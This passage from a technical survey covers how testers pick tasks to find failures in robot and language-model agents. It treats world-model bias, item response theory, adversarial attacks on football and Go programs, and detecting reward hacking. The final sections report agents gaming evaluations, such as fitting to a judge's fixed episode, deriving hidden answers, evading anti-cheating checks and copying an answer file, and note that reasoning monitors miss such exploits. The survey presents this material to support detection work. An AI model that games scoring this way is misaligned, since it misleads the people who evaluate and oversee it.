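Other world models have similar or higher correlations with real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of agent and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six agents with 90 runs each. This last test was easier because the world model received the agent's whole sequence of actions, so the generated images couldn't make the agent behave unrealistically.

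A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. Before ProWorld's developers added recordings of failures to its training data, the correlation was already 0.93. But the line through the results was

predicted success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4 percentage points

so an agent that never succeeded would have had a predicted success rate of about 18%. Adding the failures reduced this to about 11%.

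World models in several studies show the same bias towards success, probably because they learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows the robot lifting it. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated weak agents the most, which made weak and strong agents look more alike. The Veo results show that the bias isn't universal.

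AI judges can also inflate scores. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the AI judge scored about 100 generated runs roughly one point higher than people did, and sometimes gave full marks to videos in which nothing moved.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct the bias with better training data. They took successful demonstrations, altered the robot's actions partway through (for example, by making it let go too early), and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model without this training rated 80% of failing action sequences as likely successes. Four versions with the training did so for 30% to 43%. One of these also rejected more sequences that worked, 38%, up from 31%. On a set of longer tasks, it still did no better than chance at telling success from failure.

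#### Whether the failures are the right ones

A tester usually wants to know how and where the robot fails as well as how often. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in seven world models with failures in conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot picked up a cloth and dropped it, but the generated video showed it trying to grasp the basket. Both runs count as failures, so comparing success rates would not reveal the difference, but an engineer who relied on the video would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the problem was its grip.

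They also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object slightly, that made the agent's success rate drop in the simulator. In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop. This is a serious weakness in a search for failures, which depends on noticing these drops. The finding is consistent with the main lesson Ma and colleagues drew from comparing seven world models, which was that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than realistic-looking video.

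### When a world model ranks two agents the wrong way round

Suppose agent A does better than agent B on the real robot, but B does better in the world model. A developer who trusts the world model will deploy the worse agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if any such pair exists, and proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the set of possible agents is large.

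More exactly, the set must contain some agent together with every sufficiently small variation of its behaviour. Under the theorem, any world model that doesn't give every agent the same score either ranks all the agents in the same order as in reality or reverses at least one pair. In the proof, if a small change in behaviour raises the return in the world model but lowers it in reality, the agents before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two orders must be identical. Limiting the set to nearly optimal agents doesn't prevent reversals.

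The theorem doesn't apply to a short list of fixed agents, which a world model may well rank correctly, as Veo did with its eight. It also says nothing about how large the reversals are. For that, the paper gives a separate bound. Let *δ* be the world model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, over all situations and actions, and let *H* be roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the bound can be rearranged to say that no pair is reversed by more than

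*δH*(*H* − 1) / (1 + *δ*(*H* − 1))

in both the world model and reality. With an error of 1% and 10 steps, this is about 0.8 points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps it is about 50 out of 100, so the bound rules out little. The mathematics assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which doesn't describe a robot with cameras. And because *δ* is the error in the worst situation, it could be close to 1 for a video model that occasionally invents objects.

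#### Measuring the exploitability gap

Reversals are most likely to matter when a developer uses the world model to train or select new agents, since this favours agents that benefit from its mistakes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a world model tuned on familiar agents may misrank a new one that exploits a flaw in the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, propose measuring the effect directly:

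exploitability gap = return that the world model predicts for an agent optimised in it − that agent's real return

If an agent trained in a world model succeeds in 90% of generated runs but 60% of real ones, the gap in success rate is 30 percentage points. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers that use world models to evaluate or improve agents, and found essentially none that reported this gap. Most of the evidence on how well generated and real results agree therefore comes from agents that had not been optimised against the world model.

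The gap is easier to interpret when compared with the same gap for an agent trained outside the world model. If the world model already overestimates such agents by 20 points, optimisation accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. Measuring a real success rate to within about 10 points takes up to 100 physical runs, so measuring both agents could take 200. For developers who can't do that many, Yu and colleagues suggest at least testing the world model's highest-scoring plans on the real robot.

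## Choosing tasks for language-model agents

A test for a language-model agent usually consists of text, files and a checker. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent gets a bug report and the code of a real Python project, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The task has no heading or starting position to adjust, so a search like INDAGO's can't be used. Testers mostly choose from a fixed list of tasks instead, and use a performance model to decide which ones to run.

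Instead of numeric parameters, the performance model can use features of the task (such as its length), other agents' results on the same task, or a difficulty rating from a separate language model. Other agents' results serve much the same purpose as a training log, which a tester who rents a language model from a company doesn't have. The tester can often look up how dozens of older agents did on a public benchmark.

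### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *β*, and

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

An agent with ability 1 has a 50% chance of completing a task of difficulty 1, a 27% chance at difficulty 2 and a 5% chance at difficulty 4. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from a table of which agents solved which tasks, choosing the values that make the formula fit the table best. The table can have gaps, so researchers can compare agents that attempted different tasks.

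The formula ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent, because higher difficulty lowers every agent's chance of success. The factorised model *g*(*x*)*h*(*t*) for driving agents had the same property. A tester who relies on the formula will find tasks that are hard for agents in general, but not the occasional task that most agents solve and the tested agent fails.

### Predicting the difficulty of a new task

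If no agent has attempted a task, there are no results from which to estimate its difficulty. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated difficulties for the tasks that had results, then trained a linear model to predict those difficulties from features. Some features came from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The others were 15 ratings of things such as how complicated the fix was and how easy it was to verify. A language model made most of these ratings after reading the problem, the tests and the correct solution.

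The predictions were tested on tasks left out of training and scored by AUROC. SWE-bench Pro contains harder software problems, GSO requires agents to make programs faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
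| Ability and predicted difficulty | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Ability and difficulty fitted to the real results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The predictions in the first row score about 0.7 even though they treat all tasks as equally hard, because AUROC also compares successes and failures by different agents, and strong agents succeed more often. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) found the same effect in results from 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.806.

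A tester with a single agent needs to rank tasks by difficulty, and for one agent the first row of the table would score 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within each benchmark. It was 0.40 for new tasks from benchmarks in the training data and 0.23 for benchmarks outside it. In a version of the experiment with a correlation of 0.45, the model put 68% of pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions this accurate are better than choosing tasks at random, but they are far from accurate enough to replace running the tasks.

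#### Splitting the agent into model and scaffold

A language-model agent consists of the language model and a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues gave each part its own ability and added the two:

agent's ability = *θ*(model) + *θ*(scaffold)

Ge and colleagues can make predictions for a combination of language model and scaffold that nobody has run, provided that both have appeared in other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions for new combinations had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predictions based only on each task's average success rate. The method can't be used on a newly released language model, which is often what a tester has. Ge and colleagues also warn that simply adding the contributions of the model and scaffold may stop working as companies train models for particular scaffolds.

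### Measuring ability or finding failures

Predicted probabilities can help a tester measure how good an agent is or find tasks that it fails, but these goals require different tasks.

Adaptive testing, which some school exams use, works like the active testing of robots: the next task is the one that should reveal most, in this case about the agent's ability. Under the formula above, the information from a task with success probability *p* is

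information = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. It drops to 0.20 at 27% and to 0.045 at 5%, because the tester learns little from a predictable result.

For an agent with ability 1, the best tasks for measuring ability have difficulty 1. A tester looking for failures would instead choose the hardest tasks available. On 100 tasks of difficulty 4, this agent would fail about 95 and a much weaker agent with ability 0 would fail about 98, so their scores would barely differ.

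Ge and colleagues tried adaptive testing on 30 combinations of model and scaffold left out of the training data. They started by predicting each combination's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. This prediction didn't require running any tasks on the combination, and it was as accurate as an estimate from about 10 random tasks. After about 40 tasks, random and adaptive testing were about equally accurate, so most of the benefit came at the start.

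### Comparing selection methods on ten benchmarks

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared methods for finding an agent's failures and estimating its success rate. They used published results from ten benchmarks, in areas including software repair, programming contests, customer service and web browsing, with 12 to 101 agents on each. They could therefore work out what each method would have found by looking up these results instead of running any agents.

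The best method for finding failures used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate each task from 1 to 4 on five kinds of difficulty. For programming tasks, it rated the size of the change, the reasoning required, and the difficulty of finding the right place in the code, checking the result and reproducing the problem. Asgari and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale, added them up and selected the tasks with the highest totals.

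Category partition, a method from ordinary software testing, selects a varied set of tasks. It groups tasks by properties such as the project they come from, their length and whether they include an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn.

The table shows the results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each figure is the median over 13 agents.

| Tasks selected | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate | Cost of the runs |
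|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| By category partition | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
| Those that about half of the other agents solved | 39.8 | 12.6 points | $63 |
| Those with the highest difficulty ratings | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

Choosing tasks by their difficulty ratings nearly doubled the number of failures found, which is also why it gave such a poor estimate of the success rate. The median agent failed 27.2% of the whole benchmark and 53% of the selected tasks. The 25.8-point difference is the error in the table.

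Across ten benchmarks, all six difficulty-based methods that Asgari and colleagues tried found significantly more failures than random selection but estimated success rates significantly less accurately. The gain in failures found was smaller where agents already failed often. On SWE-bench Pro, where the median agent failed 73% of tasks, random selection found 88.6 failures in 122 tasks and the best method found 114.5.

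Category partition estimated success rates most accurately on five benchmarks, but on a set of programming-contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. A tester who can't check the estimate against full results would be safer with random selection.

#### Why tasks near 50% gave poor estimates

Choosing tasks that about half of the other agents had solved did badly on both goals across the benchmarks, although on SWE-bench Verified it found more failures than random selection. This result isn't evidence against adaptive testing, which takes the difficulty of each task into account when it estimates ability. Asgari and colleagues instead used the share of selected tasks that the agent solved as their estimate, and choosing tasks of middling difficulty pulls that share towards 50%.

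Another solution is to group tasks by difficulty, sample from every group, and weight each group's results by its size. Neyman allocation does this while taking more samples from the groups where results vary most. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues used other language models to form the groups and estimate how much results would vary within each one. Their estimates of average scores had up to 28% less squared error than those from uniform sampling. They tested the method on language and image benchmarks, not on agents.

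#### Failures per dollar

Hard tasks also cost more to run, which removes much of the advantage of choosing tasks by difficulty rating. Running the 100 tasks with the highest ratings cost $80 and found 53 failures. The same $80 would pay for about 178 random tasks and find about 49 failures.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python, choosing tasks by the ratings turned up 26 failures for $61, while random selection would have turned up about 31 for the same money. These comparisons between medians are rough, and they leave out the cost of the ratings themselves, which was about $8 for SWE-bench Verified. The ratings are therefore more useful when time or the number of runs is limited than when money is.

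#### Weighting failures by their consequences

A wrong payment matters more than a failed look-up, so in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) gave each of 70 airline customer-service tasks an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that can't be undone. They then replayed 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent, using earlier results to choose which task to run next.

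One method for choosing tasks uses a performance model that predicts failure from features such as whether the task involves a payment. The model is refitted after every run. For each task, the method counts the prediction as two real runs and combines it with the actual results. It then draws a plausible failure rate for each task at random, multiplies it by the task's impact score and runs the task with the highest product. The random draw gives tasks with few results a chance of being chosen.

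Choosing tasks by their features, impact scores and the results observed so far found failures with a total impact of 215.4 in 50 runs, compared with 62.2 for spreading the runs evenly. The maximum possible was 250. The same method without the task features reached 204.5, so most of the gain came from the impact scores and observed results. The relative advantage shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 700 runs, the method reached 1,054 and spreading the runs evenly reached 858.

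These totals include repeated failures on the same task, so a few tasks could account for most of the 215.4, and the advantage might be smaller for a tester who wants many different failures.

### Knowing the hard tasks without explaining the failures

Some researchers try to predict failure while the agent is working, to stop bad runs early. They often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score this well from task difficulty alone.

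One example uses two tasks from Django, a web software project. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the harder task 90%. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing, because every run of the same task gets the same predicted risk.

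In a set of 80,036 runs by three language models, a predictor that used only how often each model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. In two other sets, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the overall AUROC were between runs of different tasks, so it almost entirely measured how well a predictor ranked runs across tasks.

Early in a run, predictors that observed it were little better than those that did not. Their AUROC within tasks was mostly between 0.50 and 0.55, whether they used the agent's actions or the language model's internal activations. In simulations on one set of tasks, stopping runs early had a net benefit only once the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in the run and were better for weak agents. Across 17 language models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two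 strongest.

A model that predicts failure because a task is hard is still useful for choosing tests, since the tester only needs to know which tasks the agent is likely to fail. But even when the prediction is correct, the failure may reveal nothing particular about this agent. The prediction also doesn't show why the agent solved the harder Django task once and failed it nine times. To find that out, the tester has to compare the successful run with the failed ones.

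Repeated runs also help to confirm failures, as they did in driving. When an agent attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 203 of the tasks.

### Flawed tasks among the hardest

Broken benchmark tasks, like impossible configurations in a simulator, are likely to be among those with the lowest predicted success rates. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Language models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Krsteski and Meyer report that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that agents often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them.

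Much of the evidence on predicting difficulty comes from SWE-bench Verified, including the best AUROC that Ge and colleagues reported for new tasks and the 53 failures that Asgari and colleagues found. Difficulty estimates fitted to agents' results don't distinguish demanding problems from faulty checkers. A predictor trained on these estimates may partly learn to recognise faulty tasks, and some of the 53 failures may not have been the agent's fault. Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern on other benchmarks, so their main result doesn't depend on SWE-bench Verified.

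Krsteski and Meyer suggest using prediction errors to find flawed tasks. If agents fail a task much more often than its description suggests, something may be missing or broken. If they succeed much more often, they may have seen the solution in training. Krsteski and Meyer's data included two of the tasks that OpenAI discussed. One had missing information and was much harder than predicted, with agents succeeding in only 9% of attempts. The other showed signs of leaked solutions and was somewhat easier than predicted, with agents succeeding in 72% of attempts. Both errors were in the expected direction, but two examples are too few to show how many flawed tasks the method would catch.

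### Building new tests from a failure

Testers can also write new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether an explanation of a failure is correct.

Suppose an agent adds up some figures but stops without saving the report it was asked for. A language model reads the record of the run and proposes that the agent tends to stop after a calculation without saving the file. ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the condition that supposedly caused the error but change the setting. For example, the agent might have to query a database and save the result in a different format. If it again finds the answer without saving it, this supports the explanation. If it saves the file every time, the original failure may have had more to do with that particular task.

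Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way:

- 48 errors recurred in none of at least three siblings.
- 26 recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds.
- 20 recurred in at least two-thirds, which Huang and colleagues count as a general behaviour of the agent.
- 25 explanations had fewer than three siblings, too few to judge.

Only about one in five of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the standard for general behaviour. This is a good reason not to infer a general behaviour from one failed run, even if the explanation sounds convincing.

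The standard is also fairly easy to meet. The agent normally attempts each sibling three times, and a sibling counts if the error recurs at least once. An error that occurs in 30% of runs would recur in at least two of three siblings about 73% of the time. But if the new tasks accidentally leave out the real cause, a correct explanation will look wrong.

Most of the difficulty lies in building valid tests. ProbeAgent first checks that a reference solution passes the test and that doing nothing fails it. A separate language model then reviews the test for problems such as missing instructions or a checker that an agent could cheat. In 1,451 attempts to build a test, the first check rejected 349 candidates, and the review rejected another 638, nearly 60% of those that remained.

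#### Testing both sides of a rule

Each rule that a customer-service agent must follow sets a boundary between requests it should accept and requests it should refuse. For example, a bank's agent may have to check two personal details before changing an account, so it should accept a request from a customer who gives a date of birth and a phone number but refuse one from a customer who gives only a date of birth. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests close to these boundaries without access to the agent's instructions.

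AdaT² first holds exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts rules from its replies. It then writes tests for these rules and alters some of them with instructions such as "omit one required input". In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions gave 11,466 possible pairs, but a run could try only 400. AdaT² learns which instructions to favour from earlier attempts, based on whether the instruction could be applied to the rule and whether the agent passed the resulting test.

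Unlike the other searches described here, AdaT² favours instructions that produce tests the agent passes. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent usually follows its rules, so a test it fails may well be badly written. Favouring passed tests helps them build a set of valid tests to rerun after each change to the agent, but it also steers the search away from instructions that expose current failures. Across four kinds of customer service, a human expert confirmed failures by the original agent in only 12 of 1,176 tests.

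To see whether the tests would catch new faults, Lin and colleagues changed one rule at a time in each agent's instructions. AdaT² detected all eight altered rules for an airline agent and four of eight for a shop's agent. AgentEval, an earlier method, detected five for the airline agent and two for the shop's, but it used fewer than a third as many tests.

Because AdaT² takes its rules from the agent's replies, it can learn a mistake as a rule. If the bank's agent consistently told customers that one personal detail was enough, AdaT² could write a test that counts that answer as correct, and the agent would pass.

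## Looking for exploits

An agent reliably scores low when another party takes advantage of an exploitable weakness, but it scores high when it uses a reward exploit instead of doing the intended task.

Suppose the car on generated roads swerves off whenever it sees a certain pattern painted on the tarmac. Anyone could make it crash by painting that pattern, and its return in those runs would be very low. Now suppose the simulator gives the waypoint bonus every time the car passes a waypoint, even one it has already passed. The car could circle one waypoint until time ran out, and its return would be very high.

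A search for low predicted return can find the painted pattern if paint is among the task parameters. It won't find the circling, because the model ranks roads where the car gets a high return as the safest. This makes the tester less likely to examine exploits that yield more reward.

### Football positions that beat TiZero

TiZero is an agent that plays simulated 11-a-side football. It trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier agents by a wide margin. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for positions from which TiZero plays badly.

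Their method, MADRID, changes the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players, which are described by 42 coordinates. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts and, for each cell, keeps the worst arrangement for TiZero that it finds. This is a quality-diversity search, like DSAGE. MADRID repeats the search for each of 51 reference players: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots that come with the game.

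MADRID uses regret to measure how badly TiZero plays. The reference controls one team against TiZero, and then TiZero controls the same team against itself. A goal for that team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1 and no goal as 0. The regret is the reference's result minus TiZero's.

The regret is 1 if the reference scores from a position where TiZero fails to score, and 2 if TiZero concedes a goal there instead. Each run lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match. MADRID averages the regret over four repetitions because the game involves chance.

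On random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, so a tester who sampled at random would have concluded that TiZero was at least as good as every reference. But on about 90% of the positions MADRID selected, a reference that is weaker overall did better than TiZero. The references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the runs with the highest regret. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave away a free kick, while the reference ran at the goal and scored. TiZero shot into its own goal from some positions. It also took shots from narrow angles when a teammate was better placed. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who moved slowly with the ball could walk past three of them and score.

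Only some of these errors are clearly exploitable. Any opponent can choose to move slowly. The positions where TiZero scores own goals reveal defects that an engineer should fix, but they may not help an opponent much, because no opponent can place all 20 players and the study doesn't show that a team could steer a real match into those positions.

Keeping the highest result in each cell also favours lucky results. Suppose the reference and TiZero each score 30% of the time from some position and never concede. The true regret is 0, but about one in 43 sets of four repetitions will give an average regret of 0.75 or more. A search that tries many positions will keep some of these flukes, so a tester should rerun every position before reporting it.

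#### Where a performance model would save runs

MADRID used no learned performance model and tested every position with the real agent. Each new position took up to eight short matches, four with the reference and four with TiZero playing itself. A model that predicted regret from the 42 coordinates could discard most new positions without playing them, as DSAGE's model did with mazes.

The football search should suit a model better in one respect, because MADRID's cells depend only on where the ball starts, which the tester already knows, whereas DSAGE had to predict which cell a maze belonged in. All 51 searches could also share one model of TiZero's result against itself, since that result doesn't depend on the reference. The main difficulty would be noise in the labels, each based on four repetitions.

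### Attacks that develop move by move

A game of Go normally starts from an empty board, so there are no alternative starting positions to search, and a performance model that took only the configuration would give the same prediction for every game. The opponent's moves during the game expose a Go program's weaknesses.

The usual way to find exploits is to train an attacker, a second agent optimized only to beat the program under test. The program stays fixed while the attacker learns from thousands of games against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) used this method against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe and loses it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do this and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's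 help.

The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although Samvelyan and colleagues note that amateurs easily beat such attackers.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by a different trick, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo.
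- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. A new attacker then beat the final version in 81% of games, with less than 5% of its training compute.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, another type of neural network. Attacks based on rings of stones still beat it.

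The defences did make attacks harder. In the 91% and 81% results, KataGo examined 512 positions before each move, and both attackers did worse when it examined many more. But another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move.

A performance model trained on games from the nine rounds would have predicted that the final program loses only a few percent of the time. That was accurate for every attacker in the data, but the next attacker beat the program far more often. Describing the opponent in the model's inputs would help only if new attackers resembled old ones in ways the model could detect.

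The agent's own value estimate may be no better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo, by playing only against itself, learned a method of judging whether groups are safe that fails when a group forms a ring. If so, its estimate of who is winning is wrong in the positions a tester needs to find.

Training a new attacker is therefore still the most convincing test, but it takes a lot of computation. The attacker in the nine-round experiment needed 500 GPU-days of training to win 60% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 256 positions per move.

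### What reward exploits look like

In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, defined cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the agent broke an explicit rule or understood that a solution was unwanted. If an agent scores well in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure.

The gap can be very large. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark with tasks that last at least 12 hours, lists several cases that its developers caught while building and stress-testing it.

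| Task | What the agent did | Score it obtained | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking robot | Fitted its controller to the one episode that the judge always used | 301.5 | About 12 on average over 100 episodes |
| The dungeon game NetHack | Submitted 311 times and benefited from luck | 1,501 at best | 484 on average |
| Predicting fluid flow | Worked out the hidden answers from the judge's feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best solution based on physics |
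| Writing a program-synthesis tool | Got round the checks against cheating | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best solution by the intended route |

ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks, so these scores don't measure how agents perform on the finished benchmark. The judge now uses many hidden random seeds for walking and other tasks that involve chance.

Running the walking robot on 100 episodes was enough to expose it without a performance model. When a stricter test takes so little effort, testers should run it every time. A model is useful when the stricter test takes a lot of work, for example because an expert has to read thousands of lines of code. The model can then help to decide which runs the expert should look at.

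### Scores far above the prediction

One way to choose runs for inspection is to look for scores well above the model's prediction. The difference between an actual and a predicted score is called a residual. For a task that the agent either passes or fails, with predicted probability of success *p*, the standardised residual is

*r* = (*y* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A pass on a task with a predicted success rate of 5% has a residual of about 4.4. A pass on a task with a predicted rate of 90% has a residual of only 0.33, so it raises no suspicion.

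Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested this on results from 18 language models in programming, mathematics and general knowledge. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then changed between 0.5% and 5% of the recorded results to imitate contamination, where a model has seen the answers in advance. The residuals distinguished the false passes well, with an AUROC above 0.995 and an AUPRC between 0.80 and 0.99.

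This was close to the easiest possible test. The experiment used altered records rather than real exploits, and Li and colleagues put the false passes where weak models had failed hard tasks, which is where a pass is most surprising. They also estimated the models' abilities from their original results. A tester with a new agent must estimate its ability from results that may already include exploits.

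Unexpected but honest passes also cause false alarms. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, each with a predicted success rate of 5%, it should pass about 50 of them honestly. If it passes another 10 by exploiting the scoring, all 60 passes have the same residual, and only one in six is an exploit. Someone has to read the logs to tell them apart.

*DualEval* flags individual results. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses similar statistics to flag benchmark questions that are probably invalid. This can help a tester find a faulty scorer, but not the runs in which an agent exploited it.

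### Predicting two scores

A tester can also train two performance models, one for the official score and one for a stricter score, and search for tasks where their predictions differ most. The table shows an invented example for a programming agent. The official score comes from automatic tests, and the stricter score comes from an expert who reads the code.

| Kind of task | Predicted official pass rate | Predicted strict pass rate | Difference |
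|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Make a program faster | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Rewrite a module | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

A search for low predicted scores would choose the rewriting tasks, where the agent simply performs badly. A search for the largest predicted difference between the official score and the expert's judgement would choose the speed tasks. Suppose the tester runs 20 speed tasks, and the agent passes 17 by the official tests but only 6 by the expert's judgement. The official score was then wrong in 11 runs. If the expert had instead checked 20 runs spread evenly over the three kinds of task, the official score would have been wrong in about four.

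Some of those 11 runs may be honest mistakes that the automatic tests missed. The score is misleading either way by NIST's definition, but the fix may differ. More thorough tests would catch the mistakes, while an agent that edits the timing code needs stricter limits on what it can change.

The strict model is trained on strict scores, so the expert first has to check a sample of earlier runs. If the expert could check every run, the second model would be unnecessary, and each exploit would appear as a failure with a low strict score.

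#### What researchers have tested

The search in this example is a proposal, but researchers have tested the comparison it relies on, mostly for whole benchmarks. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compares a language model's score on a public benchmark with its score on a similar one that it's less likely to have seen. It uses about 20 other models to learn how scores on the two benchmarks normally relate. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, so its expected score on the public one is 37%. It actually scores 72%, which is 35 points higher than expected.

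They tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. With new questions of the same kind as the second benchmark, it detected 98% of these models, compared with 71% for the best older method. This is much stronger evidence than the altered records in *DualEval* provide, because these models had actually trained on the questions. But the method gives one result for a whole benchmark and can't identify the runs or tasks responsible. *CleanScore* (2026) measures a similar advantage on public benchmarks and reports it as a range to show the uncertainty.

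*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a second score to watch for an exploit while an agent was working. The agent's job was to write benchmarks that other AI models would find hard. It could have cheated by targeting quirks of the two models it used for testing, so the researchers also ran a third model and never showed the agent its results. On one benchmark, written with detailed directions from a person, the two known models scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100. The third scored 39.1, so the benchmark was also hard for a model whose results the agent had not seen.

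Agreement between the scores rules out only that exploit. Impossible tasks would have lowered all three scores, so the researchers also had a language model review each benchmark for errors.

Showing a monitor the official score doesn't achieve the same thing, because a high score is informative only when compared with what an honest agent would have earned. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's reasoning during training to detect when it started exploiting its scoring rubric. The monitors missed the exploit in three of six training runs, and access to the score made them no more accurate in the other three.

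### Exploits that leave the score unchanged

Both kinds of comparison depend on the exploit raising the score. Often it doesn't, because the agent could have done the task honestly.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploits separately from success. Thirteen language models from 2024 and 2025 worked on data processing, log analysis and similar tasks. A program outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct answer, and a set of rules searched the logs for six types of exploit:

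- using leaked answers or other information outside the task;
- altering the scoring;
- skipping required steps and making up their results;
- satisfying a superficial check without doing the work;
- tailoring a solution to the visible tests;
- disrupting the scoring to avoid a bad result.

The exploit rate ranged from 0% for two of the models to 13.9% for another. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them. The answers were correct, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. o3 succeeded on 87.9% of the tasks overall, so its pass in this run was unsurprising, and a stricter check of the answer would also have passed it.

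Thaman then made exploits harder, for example by limiting which files the agent could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. Blocking an exploit lowers the score only if the agent needed it, so a tester who compared success rates under the two conditions would have seen almost no difference. The same comparison worked well in a case reported by NIST. The evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance dropped by about 15% when it blocked the website hosting many of the answers.

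The rules may have missed some exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules hadn't flagged and found no exploits, but that result is consistent with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is nearly as high as the average rate at which the rules caught them.

#### Predicting the exploit itself

With logs like these, a tester could train a performance model to predict whether the agent will use an exploit, rather than what it will score. The tester could then look for exploits with the same methods used to find rare failures.

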